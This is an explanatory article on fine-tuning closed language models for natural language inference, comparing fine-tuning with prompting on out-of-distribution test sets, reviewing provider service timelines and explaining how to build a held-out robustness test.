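# Making fine-tuned closed language models generalise beyond their training data: data selection and synthetic data

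## Closed models, fine-tuning services and unfamiliar inputs

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of a particular task. Each example pairs an input with the desired answer, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until its answers resemble those in the examples. Companies fine-tune general models to sort support tickets, pull dates out of contracts or check claims against documents. Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights and customers can use the models only through the developer's service. To fine-tune one, a customer uploads a file of examples, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer gets an address for sending requests to the tuned model.

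Fine-tuning usually improves a model on inputs that resemble the training examples, but it can make the model worse on other inputs. With a closed model, choosing the examples is nearly the only way a customer can keep the gain and limit the loss.

In-distribution inputs come from the same source as the training examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ from the training examples in subject, style, difficulty or how they were constructed. In-distribution test inputs don't appear in the training data either, so "unfamiliar" means different in kind, not just unseen. Robustness is accuracy on OOD test sets. The prompted model is the model before fine-tuning, with instructions and a few worked examples in its input. The generator is the model that produces the answer, and a gate is a rule or second model that decides whether the user sees it. Robustness depends on the generator, because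 a gate can withhold a wrong answer but can't correct it.

### Natural language inference

The most direct evidence on closed models comes from *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, in which Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash and Cohere's Command R. They trained the models on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails a second text, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (labelled "neutral"). A premise might be "In the ward, a nurse is reading a chart beside an empty bed."

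| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the ward is reading. | Entailment | The nurse is someone |
| The patient has gone home. | Neutral | The bed may be empty for other reasons |
| Nobody in the ward is reading. | Contradiction | The nurse is reading |

NLI has practical uses, since checking a summary against its source document takes the same form. It also suits the study of robustness, because researchers have built many NLI test sets from different materials, all with the same labels or a simplified version of them. Stacey and colleagues drew most of their training data from SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 examples whose premises are photo captions. The ward example is similar to what a model trained on those captions has seen. Other inputs would be out-of-distribution in subject (an insurance clause), in difficulty (a four-sentence premise) or in how they were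 constructed (a hypothesis written specifically to make a model fail).

### Shortcuts

A model can get many natural language inference (NLI) labels right without using the premise. Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues both showed this in 2018 with classifiers given only the hypothesis (hypothesis-only models). The correct label depends on how the premise and hypothesis relate, but these classifiers still did far better than guessing on SNLI because the people who wrote the hypotheses had left traces of the label in their wording. People asked for a sentence that is false of a photograph often negate something, so words like "nobody" and "never" are especially common in the contradictions.

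Such a trace is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training set but not in general. For example, the hypothesis "Nobody in the ward is reading" contradicts the premise about the nurse, but it is entailed by the premise "The ward has been empty since noon".

An invented example shows why training favours the shortcut. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 training hypotheses contain a negation word, and that 900 of those 1,000 are contradictions. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it meets a negation word gets 900 of them right, while a model that compares the two sentences properly might get all 1,000. Comparing the sentences therefore improves on the shortcut in only 100 examples, or 1% of the training set. The in-distribution test set comes from the same writers and has the same proportions, so the shortcut also scores 90% on its negated hypotheses, and the score doesn't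 reveal that the model is using it. On a dataset where negation words occur equally often under all three labels, the shortcut gets a third of the negated hypotheses right.

Models that score equally well on test data from the same source as their training data can differ widely on unfamiliar inputs. Stacey and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, an open model from 2019, on all of SNLI and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on only 10,000 SNLI examples. On SNLI's own test set, RoBERTa-large scored 92.6% and GPT-4o-mini scored 92.5%. On the second and third rounds of ANLI, a test collection that people wrote to defeat models, RoBERTa-large scored 29.4% and 28.3%, below the one third expected from random guessing, while GPT-4o-mini scored 58.1% and 55.4%. Shortcuts are only part of the reason for RoBERTa-large's low scores. ANLI's writers targeted models like RoBERTa, and their examples also require harder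 reasoning, so a low score does not by itself show whether a model uses a shortcut, or which one. Fine-tuning also lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the harder test sets by about five points compared with prompting alone.

### What the customer controls

The customer always controls the examples: which inputs go in, with which answers, and how many of each. Some providers add a few numerical settings. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three:

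- The number of epochs, meaning complete passes over the training file.
- The learning-rate multiplier, which scales how far the weights move at each step. A lower value guards against overfitting, that is, against fitting the training examples too closely.
- The adapter size. Google does not retrain the whole model but trains a comparatively small set of additional parameters, an adapter, which works together with the original weights. A larger adapter can pick up more complex tasks and needs more data.

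Google recommends leaving all three settings at their defaults for a first job. Stacey and colleagues used the defaults throughout because an ordinary customer may have no money for trials. The default number of epochs was two for GPT-4o-mini, one for Command R and thirteen for Gemini-2.0-Flash, so comparing providers at default settings is partly a comparison of the defaults.

Limits on file size are seldom an obstacle to adding training examples, but cost can be. In December 2025 Google Cloud accepted up to ten million text examples for Gemini 2.5 models. Google charges by the training token (a piece of text), and counts training tokens as the tokens in the file multiplied by the number of epochs, or passes through the data. Each added example therefore costs money at every epoch, which is why Stacey and colleagues kept the number of examples at 10,000 and replaced examples instead of adding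 them.

The provider does not give customers the model's weights or the loss function, the formula that turns the model's errors into a number for training to reduce. Customers also have little view of training dynamics, which are how the model's answer to a given example changes during training. Researchers with open models use those dynamics to tell hard examples from mislabelled ones, but Stacey and colleagues could not.

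The availability of output probabilities varies by model. When a model answers "contradiction", it has computed a probability for that label and for the alternatives, and these probabilities help identify examples where its prediction is uncertain. Stacey and colleagues could obtain them for GPT-4o-mini but not for Gemini or Command R. Newer models do not necessarily provide them. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 without support for log probabilities, the form in which services usually return these numbers.

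Some services have begun to give customers more information about training and more control over it. Google can save a copy of the tuned model, called a checkpoint, after each epoch, and gives each checkpoint its own address. A customer could send the training examples to every checkpoint and record how the answers change, which would give a coarse picture of the training dynamics but require extra requests. Google Cloud also offers reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model produces several candidate answers and the customer supplies up to 16 reward functions to score them. This gives the customer some control over the training objective, and a reward function might give higher scores to correct answers on examples where the shortcut fails. Stacey and colleagues did not test reinforcement fine-tuning; they used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with fixed answers.

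AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* is a service for building custom models. Customers can train from early checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models, mix Amazon's training data with their own, and use reward functions that run in their own systems. This gives them more control than uploading a file for fine-tuning, but presumably takes more work.

### Methods that need the model's internals

Researchers had been fighting shortcuts for years before closed models became common, and most of their methods change the training process. To see why they are out of reach, it helps to look at what training reduces. For an example with input x and correct label y, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y, and training lowers the average over all n examples:

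L = (1/n) · Σ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 on that example. If the model guesses evenly among three labels, the correct label gets a probability of one third and the loss is about 1.10.

In **reweighting**, the researcher trains a bias model, such as a hypothesis-only classifier, and then multiplies each example's loss by a weight that is small where the bias model already gets the label right. A simple weight is one minus the bias model's probability for the correct label. If the classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 for "Nobody in the ward is reading", the nurse example gets a weight of 0.1. In the empty ward example, the correct label is entailment and the classifier gives it perhaps 0.05, so the weight is 0.95 and this exception counts more than nine times as much as the typical case.

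**Product of experts** leaves the example weights unchanged and multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescaling the results to add up to one. Training adjusts only the main model to lower the loss of the combination. If the main model still gives every label equal probability, the combination gives the correct label in the nurse example a probability of 0.9, thanks to the bias model, and the loss is 0.11 instead of the 1.10 the main model would have alone. Learning the shortcut would therefore lower the loss only slightly, and most of the possible reduction is in examples where the bias model fails. After training, the researcher discards the bias model.

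In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues used **distributionally robust optimisation** to train a model on NLI examples, reducing the loss of whichever group was doing worst. They divided the examples into six groups, by the three labels and by whether a negation word was present. According to Stacey and colleagues, this raised accuracy on the worst group but lowered it overall. The method has to track each group's loss during training and adjust the emphasis accordingly.

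All three require control over the loss function, which a supervised fine-tuning service does not give the customer. Related methods use a bias model to correct the model's probabilities at inference time. They need no access to training but do need output probabilities, so whether they are feasible depends on the provider and the model.

The customer may lose less by this than the size of the literature suggests. Stacey and colleagues collected earlier results for models trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, a broader NLI collection. On MNLI's two test sets, BERT, an older open model, scored 0.8 and 0.5 points lower with product of experts than with ordinary training. MNLI was not built around the hypothesis-only shortcut, so the method may well do better where that shortcut is the main problem. But Ravichander and colleagues found in 2023 that reducing one bias can also make a model rely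 more on another.

A customer can also get part of this effect by repeating examples in the training file. An example that occurs three times enters the average loss three times, which has roughly the same effect as giving it a weight of three. This is a crude substitute for weighting, because the customer pays for every copy and the number of copies is fixed once training starts. Still, Idrissi and colleagues reported in 2021 that balancing the sizes of the groups in the training data also raises accuracy on the worst group, without any change to the loss.

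Stacey and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that no existing method for improving robustness works within the limits of closed services. Their own survey of earlier work describes ways of filtering biased examples out of a training set, which a customer could do with a small open model before uploading anything. They found no earlier study that tried to restore a closed model's robustness within a realistic budget. Either way, the customer's remaining option is to change the data by selecting other examples, removing some or writing new ones.

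### The services in December 2026

Fine-tuning a closed model depends on the provider continuing to offer the service, and OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting them from everyone else on 6 January 2027.

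Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI shuts down their base model, which gives many customers little extra time. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, all shut down on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last date for new fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI announced this on 14 October 2026, giving three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations* list had already set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini.

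Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its own platform, Foundry, on a different timetable. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft employee who posts as davevoutila (2026) promised that existing customers could fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September 2026 and use the tuned models until 31 March 2027. For the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, Microsoft planned to allow training until the base model retires and to keep tuned models running for another year.

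| Date | Service | What ends |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | OpenAI | New jobs for organisations that had never fine-tuned |
| 2 July 2026 | OpenAI | New jobs for organisations with no recent use of a tuned model |
| End of September 2026 at the earliest | Microsoft Foundry | Training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers |
| 6 January 2027 | OpenAI | New jobs for all remaining customers |
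| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their tuned versions |
| 31 March 2027 | Microsoft Foundry | Use of tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |

Google still offers fine-tuning, but it has been slow to make its newer models tunable. In a forum post from the spring of 2026, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production expected the base model to shut down in June and could find no tunable successor. In *Allowlist request*, another customer asked for special access to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because only the 2.5 models appeared in the menu. Both accounts come from customers, not Google. By July 2026, Google Cloud was using Gemini 3.5 Flash as the base model in its sample tuning job, which suggests that the gap had at least partly closed. The sample does not guarantee access for every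 account, but customers can check the tuning menu in their own project.

Before collecting examples, customers of Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral or any other provider should find out which base models can be tuned, who may start a job, when each base model retires, and how long its tuned versions keep running. OpenAI shuts down tuned models together with their base model, whereas Microsoft plans to keep some running for a year longer. Either way, the customer cannot move a tuned model to a new base model, because the adapter or changed weights fit only the original. The provider holds these and the base model, so the customer cannot take the tuned model elsewhere.

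The training examples and test set can be reused with a new base model, so it makes sense to put the effort into them and treat each tuned model as temporary. When a base model retires, the customer can run the same test on the proposed successor, first with a prompt alone, and fine-tune again only if prompting falls short and the provider still allows fine-tuning. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests against the old and new models before switching. This has to be done while both models are available, which for GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's platform means before 14 January.

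Both files should live on the customer's own systems. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals dashboard, where many customers kept their tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026. It helps to record where each example came from, who or what labelled it, and which model's output led to its selection. An example that was difficult for one model may be easy for its successor, and without that record nobody can tell which selections to revisit.

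## Deciding between prompting and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is worthwhile when the gain on familiar inputs outweighs the loss on unfamiliar ones. Stacey and colleagues measured both for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash. They tested each model on SNLI's own test set and on eleven out-of-distribution (OOD) sets, first with a prompt alone and then after fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI examples. The Challenge-OOD group contains the six OOD sets on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70%, and Standard-OOD contains the other five.

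| Accuracy (%) | SNLI | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.02 | 64.75 | 83.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| Change | +7.45 | −5.13 | −3.40 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, prompted | 82.39 | 76.85 | 79.15 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, fine-tuned | 92.61 | 65.90 | 81.38 |
| Change | +10.22 | −10.95 | +2.23 |

Both models improved on SNLI and got worse on Challenge-OOD. On Standard-OOD, GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy while Gemini gained a little.

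The averages combine very different results on individual test sets. Both models gained two to six points on the two MNLI sets, whose creators collected them in much the same way as SNLI. GPT-4o-mini's loss on Standard-OOD comes mostly from SciTail, a school science set, where its score fell from 84.62% to 72.55%. About two thirds of Gemini's loss on Challenge-OOD comes from two sets. Its score fell from 92.30% to 75.76% on COPA-NLI, which asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third, and from 85.10% to 58.82% on INLI-I.

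INLI-I tests whether a model recognises conclusions that a text implies but doesn't state. In one example, whispers follow a woman who drops litter in her own overgrown yard, and the hypothesis is that her neighbours dislike the neglect. The correct label is entailment, but a model that has just learned SNLI's more literal labels might well answer "neutral". Some of the loss may therefore come from a change in what the model counts as entailment, and it may understand the text as well as before.

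The result also depends on how the test sets are grouped. ANLI's first round is in Challenge-OOD only because fine-tuning lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on it from 77.00% to 65.98%. If the sets are grouped by prompted score instead, that round moves to the easier group, and GPT-4o-mini loses 4.0 points on the harder sets and 4.7 on the easier ones. So there is little evidence that GPT-4o-mini loses more on harder inputs. Gemini loses far more on the harder sets under either grouping.

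### The missing reasoning

The prompted models received three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, which leads a model to write out its reasoning before it gives a label. The fine-tuned models instead learned to give the label directly. Stacey and colleagues confirm this in an appendix on mathematics, where they leave reasoning out of the training data partly to be consistent with their NLI experiments. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from dropping the reasoning, and a customer could recover that part without changing which examples are used for training.

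Testing the prompted model without reasoning, and a model fine-tuned on examples that include reasoning, would separate the effects. The paper includes neither test for NLI.

In the mathematics experiment, training on 10,000 problems from one collection raised the model's accuracy from 29.02% to 49.05% on that collection and from 15.86% to 19.11% on seven others. The prompted model solved only 22.73% of MATH500, a set of competition problems. That is low for GPT-4o-mini and suggests that it, like the fine-tuned model, answered without showing its working. If so, neither model reasoned before answering, which may be why the OOD loss disappeared. Nearly all of the OOD gain comes from MinervaMath, where accuracy rose from 14.66% to 36.44%. On the other six sets, the prompted model averages 16.1% and the fine-tuned model 16.2%.

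Reasoning doesn't always help, though. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) prompted four closed models to sort patent documents on two datasets. Compared with a plain instruction, asking for brief reasoning lowered the score in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. With Claude Opus 4.6, F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) fell from 0.785 to 0.710 on the first dataset. Sorting patents into fixed categories probably needs fewer steps of inference than ANLI, so the result may not carry over to NLI. A customer can check this cheaply by running the same prompt with and without reasoning.

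The comparison has two other weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini's prompted score comes from a single run, while each fine-tuned score is an average of five. Gemini also trained for many more epochs than GPT-4o-mini because the providers' defaults differ, and this may explain its larger drop on Challenge-OOD. The paper gives no prompted score for Command R, which would have been a useful third case.

### More examples and smaller models

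Adding more training data may not help when a fine-tuned model's accuracy falls on unfamiliar inputs. Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 SNLI examples and found that the larger training sets didn't improve accuracy on such inputs.

| Training examples | SNLI | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.18 | 59.71 | 80.95 |
| 10,000 | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
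| 20,000 | 92.78 | 59.57 | 79.18 |

Quadrupling the training data raised accuracy by 0.6 points on SNLI, left it unchanged on Challenge-OOD and lowered it by 1.8 points on Standard-OOD. (The original table's caption reverses this result, with more examples improving robustness and lowering accuracy on SNLI, but the paper's discussion matches the numbers.) Most of the decline on Standard-OOD again comes from SciTail, where accuracy fell from 76.54% to 69.65%.

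Halving the training set from 10,000 examples to 5,000 lowers the SNLI score by only 0.3 points and halves the training cost, so it makes sense to start with a small set. However, the smallest run already showed nearly all of the drop in performance on Challenge-OOD, and it is not known whether training on 500 examples would cause a smaller drop.

The opposite approach is to train a much smaller model on all the available data. Encoders such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa are open models that read a text and output a label instead of generating text. They are cheap to run, and their owner has full control over the training. Stacey and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large and two DeBERTa models on all of SNLI.

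| Model | Training examples | SNLI | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 550,000 | 92.63 | 42.62 | 76.92 |
| DeBERTa-base | 550,000 | 92.64 | 41.99 | 76.32 |
| DeBERTa-large | 550,000 | 93.13 | 48.42 | 79.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| Command R | 10,000 | 91.14 | 59.48 | 82.51 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 10,000 | 92.61 | 65.90 | 81.38 |

DeBERTa-large had the best score on SNLI and scored about the same as GPT-4o-mini on Standard-OOD, but on Challenge-OOD it was 11 points behind the weakest closed model. An encoder may therefore be enough if the unfamiliar inputs are no harder than the training data. For harder inputs, a fine-tuned closed model is much better, and prompting the same model is better still. The encoders are smaller, saw far less text before fine-tuning and trained on 55 times as many SNLI examples, so the table doesn't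 show why they do worse than the closed models on harder inputs.

### Evidence that fine-tuning generalises as well as prompting

Other researchers have found no loss. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier studies had compared large prompted models with small fine-tuned ones, so they tested both methods on the same models, from the open OPT family (125 million to 30 billion parameters). They either put sixteen examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them. For NLI, the OOD test was part of HANS, a set built to catch models that answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. For example, "The porter called the nurse" reuses every word of "The nurse called the porter" but doesn't follow from it.

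When the sixteen examples came from RTE, a small NLI dataset, fine-tuning beat prompting on HANS by 12 points for the 6.7B-parameter model and 11 points for the 13B model, but was 2 points behind for the 30B model. With examples from MNLI, fine-tuning was ahead by 9 points at 6.7B and 8 points at 13B, with no difference at 30B. Fine-tuning on more examples, up to 128, also improved out-of-distribution accuracy in the larger models.

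These results are compatible with the losses in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. OPT responded poorly to prompting. With MNLI examples, most of the prompted versions did about as well on HANS as always giving the more common answer, so fine-tuning could hardly do worse. GPT-4o-mini already does NLI well before fine-tuning, so its performance has more room to fall. Mosbach and colleagues also didn't use step-by-step reasoning with either method, so fine-tuning didn't remove any. Their training sets were tiny as well. With sixteen examples the model is still learning what the task is, whereas with 5,000 it has seen enough to learn patterns specific to one dataset.

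Their results also depended on which checkpoint they chose. When they chose the one with the best in-distribution score, only the largest models did well on HANS. When they chose by OOD score, smaller models scored well too, and 50 OOD examples were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones. A customer whose provider saves a checkpoint after each epoch could use a similarly small OOD set to choose among them.

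*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow fixed rules, so models can use almost no earlier knowledge. In most models, fine-tuning did better than prompting on strings from the language used for training. On increasingly different languages, the two did almost equally well. Fine-tuning may have caused no loss because models have little existing skill in an invented language for it to displace. By contrast, Lampinen and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning generalised worse than prompting on reversed facts and other rule-based inferences.

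None of these studies tests reinforcement fine-tuning, and none compares a closed reasoning model's performance on unfamiliar inputs before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on bare labels could do more harm than it did to GPT-4o-mini, since such a model relies more on writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement fine-tuning might preserve the reasoning better because it scores answers that the model produces itself, but this is a guess.

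### Where fine-tuning wins

Fine-tuning makes the most sense when future inputs will look like the training examples. In the patent study, Yousefiramandi and Cooney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and compared it with prompted closed models many times its size. The fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 0.860 on the first dataset and 0.785 on the second. The best prompted model, Claude Opus 4.6 with five worked examples, reached 0.823 and 0.752.

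The 3.7-point gap on the first test set is narrower than it looks, because it amounts to about 15 of 400 documents. The closed models were also tested with prompts written for the fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned model's figures are not very stable, since the same Llama configuration scored 0.873 and 0.858 in a separate training run, and some runs failed altogether. Still, a small model that almost anyone can afford to run at least matched the strongest closed model in the test.

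Baroian (2025), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?*, made a similar comparison within a single closed model. He fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on just 100 examples of finding drugs, side effects and symptoms in patients' forum posts. With a long, detailed prompt, fine-tuning raised F1 from 78.7 to 87.1. But the untuned model reached 83.1 with a shorter, simpler prompt, so rewriting the prompt gave about half the improvement of fine-tuning, at no training cost.

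The broadest recent evidence comes from *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026), which took 46 test sets from 23 published papers and replaced each paper's method with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every option in a fixed list. With only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of the 46 test sets. It did so on only 4 of the 38 test sets where the original method had been trained on the paper's own labels.

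The most common reason for falling short was a convention that the label's name doesn't reveal. In one hate speech dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting supremacist groups, and Jev took the label literally. SNLI has such conventions too. Its annotators assumed that both sentences describe the same photograph, so "A man is asleep" contradicts "A man is cooking", although the sentences could be about different men. Fine-tuning teaches such rules without anyone writing them down, which probably explains part of the gain on SNLI and on the similar MNLI.

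*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) gives another example, in which models decide whether a search query is too ambiguous to answer. A fine-tuned Granite model with 3 billion parameters was right 96.6% of the time, 17.2 percentage points more than prompted GPT-4o. GPT-4o labelled too many ambiguous queries as clear, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, labelled too many clear ones as ambiguous. A likely explanation is that neither prompted model had learned the dataset's threshold for calling a query ambiguous.

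Customers with a few hundred labelled examples have an option between prompting and fine-tuning. On 13 of their tasks, Šuppa and Kopčan used 500 labelled examples to rewrite the questions automatically, correct Jev's probabilities and combine its answers in a small statistical model. This closed a median of 72% of the gap to the published method, and each search for better questions cost about $1.66. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on the same examples closed 97%.

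In all of these wins, the test data came from the same source as the training data. On INLI, the collection that contains INLI-I, the method published with the dataset and trained on its labels scored 92.4%, against 76.8% for prompted Jev. Gemini lost 26 points on INLI-I after being fine-tuned on SNLI, a different dataset. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the studies divided and labelled the data differently, but training helped when the examples came from the target dataset and hurt when they came from another.

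A fine-tuned model can also win on familiar data by relying on a shortcut. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, had models recognise Reddit posts from an anxiety forum, 69.3% of which contain the word "anxiety" or a variant. They then deleted the names of all the conditions and tested again. A small fine-tuned Qwen model lost 25.4 points, more than a simple classifier based on word counts, while a prompted frontier model lost 8.6. The models differ in size as well as training, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference. But a tool for finding people with anxiety is most useful for those who haven't yet named it, and the fine-tuned model is likely to do much worse on their posts than it did on the original test.

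### Finding the break-even point

How much unfamiliar traffic can a customer tolerate before prompting becomes the better choice? Let G be the accuracy that fine-tuning gains on familiar inputs, L the accuracy it loses on unfamiliar ones, and s the share of requests that are unfamiliar. Fine-tuning gains (1 − s) · G and loses s · L. The two are equal when

s = G / (G + L)

Below this share fine-tuning gives more correct answers overall, and above it prompting does. The scores of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini give these values:

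| Model | Unfamiliar inputs | G | L | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Like Challenge-OOD | 7.45 | 5.13 | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Like Standard-OOD | 7.45 | 3.40 | 69% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Like Challenge-OOD | 10.22 | 10.95 | 48% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Like Standard-OOD | 10.22 | −2.23 | None: fine-tuning always wins |

Suppose a customer uses GPT-4o-mini for 10,000 requests a month, and 30% of them resemble Challenge-OOD. The fine-tuned model answers about 8,260 correctly and the prompted model about 7,890. If that share rises to 70%, the fine-tuned model answers about 6,950 correctly and the prompted model about 7,080.

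These break-even shares are high, and for many customers the real ones will be lower. One reason is that a better prompt can shrink G. If it halved the gap on familiar inputs, roughly as in the GPT-4o experiment on forum posts, and changed nothing on unfamiliar ones, the first figure in the table would fall from 59% to 42%. Mistakes on unfamiliar inputs may also do more harm, for instance because nobody is watching for them. If such a mistake does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, L becomes k · L, and with k = 3 the break-even share is 33%. The share also depends on the estimate of L. A true loss of 3 points instead of 5.13 would raise the share to 71%, and a loss of 7 would lower it to 52%.

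Money usually matters less than accuracy here. Stacey and colleagues paid about $5 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 examples. A prompted model costs more per request because the customer pays for the instructions and worked examples in each prompt, and for any reasoning the model writes. If, for illustration, a prompted request costs $0.0008 and a fine-tuned one $0.0003, the saving covers the $5 after 10,000 requests. Paying people 10 cents for each of the 10,000 labels would raise the total to $1,005, which the saving would cover after about two million requests.

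At those prices, prompting costs an extra $5 a month for 10,000 requests. When 70% of the traffic is unfamiliar, it gives about 136 more correct answers, at less than 4 cents each, which few customers would refuse to pay.

The saving isn't automatic. A provider may charge more per token for a fine-tuned model, and the training examples have to use the short prompt the customer intends to send later. Baroian kept the long prompt in both training and use, and his fine-tuned model took 819 seconds to process the test set. The untuned model took 805 seconds with the same prompt and 409 seconds with the short one.

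A customer can make the decision in this order:

1. Write the best prompt possible, including the labelling conventions that the label names leave out, and test it with and without reasoning. If it is accurate enough, stop there.
2. Read through a sample of recent requests and estimate how many differ from the available training examples, and in what way.
3. Fine-tune on a small set, perhaps 500 to 5,000 examples, and measure G and L against the best prompt.
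4. Use the fine-tuned model if the unfamiliar share is well below the break-even point. If it is close, stay with the prompt, which needs no retraining when the provider retires the base model.

Customers can use both models if they can tell familiar requests from unfamiliar ones, for example because the unfamiliar ones come from a new product or department. They can then send familiar requests to the fine-tuned model and the rest to the prompted one. In the example with 30% unfamiliar traffic, perfect sorting would raise the number of correct answers from about 8,260 to 8,415.

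## Building the out-of-distribution test

The break-even calculation needs an estimate of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar inputs, and that estimate can only come from an OOD test. The customer should build the test before choosing any training examples:

1. List the ways in which future inputs may differ from the training examples. Suppose a company trains a model to check its support staff's answers against its help articles. Later inputs might concern a new product, come from chat transcripts, draw on several sentences at once, or depend on something the article only implies.
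2. Find or write a separate test set for each difference. One mixed set would give one score, and a fall on the chat transcripts could disappear behind a rise elsewhere.
3. Have two people label every example independently, using the same guidelines as for the training data.
4. Before the first training job, fix the examples, the prompt, the scoring rule and the number of training runs.
5. Test the prompted and fine-tuned models on every set, and don't use the results to change the training data or settings.

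Different people should write the training and test examples. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) kept some writers' work out of its training data. Before training on the new data, RoBERTa scored about the same on the whole test set (31.1%) as on those writers' examples (31.4%), but after training it scored 53.7% and 49.7%. About four points of the 53.7% therefore seem to come from familiarity with particular writers. Examples that share a source text should also be on the same side of the split, since NLI datasets often reuse a premise with several hypotheses.

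### Why tuning on the test spoils it

Tuning spoils the test. It means using test results to choose anything about the training, such as the examples, the number of epochs or the checkpoint.

The first is luck. If five training files are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of one point, the highest-scoring file will look about 1.2 points better than it is, on average. With ten files, it will look about 1.5 points better.

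The second problem remains even with perfectly precise scores. If a model does badly on science questions and the customer adds science examples until the score recovers, the training data now covers science. The test was meant to measure how the model handles subjects nobody anticipated, but the science score now measures how it handles a subject it was trained on and reveals little about the next unanticipated one.

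A customer can still use some out-of-distribution (OOD) examples to make decisions, as Mosbach and colleagues did when they used 50 to choose checkpoints. Those examples belong in a development set. The final test should differ from the training data in other ways, because a fresh sample of the same kind would only correct for choices that happened to suit the development examples. Stacey and colleagues used no OOD data to choose their settings, and their comparison with earlier work listed separately the methods that had.

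### The test sets in the NLI study

The table lists Stacey and colleagues' eleven OOD test sets. For each set, it gives the mean and standard deviation of GPT-4o-mini's accuracy over five fine-tuning runs on SNLI.

| Test set | Main difference from SNLI | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Challenge-OOD** | | | |
| ANLI round 1 | Wikipedia passages, with hypotheses written to fool a model | 65.98 | 0.8 |
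| ANLI round 2 | The same, written against a stronger model | 58.10 | 1.1 |
| ANLI round 3 | Also news, fiction, formal speech and instructions | 55.38 | 0.9 |
| COPA-NLI | Compares two possible causes or effects | 56.20 | 2.3 |
| INLI-I | Conclusions that the text only implies | 61.42 | 4.3 |
| WANLI | GPT-3's imitations of difficult MNLI examples | 60.62 | 0.7 |
| **Standard-OOD** | | | |
| FEVER-NLI | Factual claims paired with retrieved evidence | 71.21 | 0.7 |
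| SciTail | School science | 72.55 | 3.4 |
| INLI-NLI | The rest of INLI | 80.21 | 1.2 |
| MNLI matched | Several genres of speech and writing | 86.93 | 0.5 |
| MNLI mismatched | Further genres | 87.24 | 0.7 |

To build ANLI, each writer was given a passage and a target label and had up to five attempts, or ten in later rounds, to write a hypothesis that the model would misjudge. Other people then checked the label. The first round targeted a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI, and the later rounds targeted groups of RoBERTa models. The test sets for the three rounds have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 examples, with the three labels equally common. ANLI differs from SNLI in length, subject and construction all at once.

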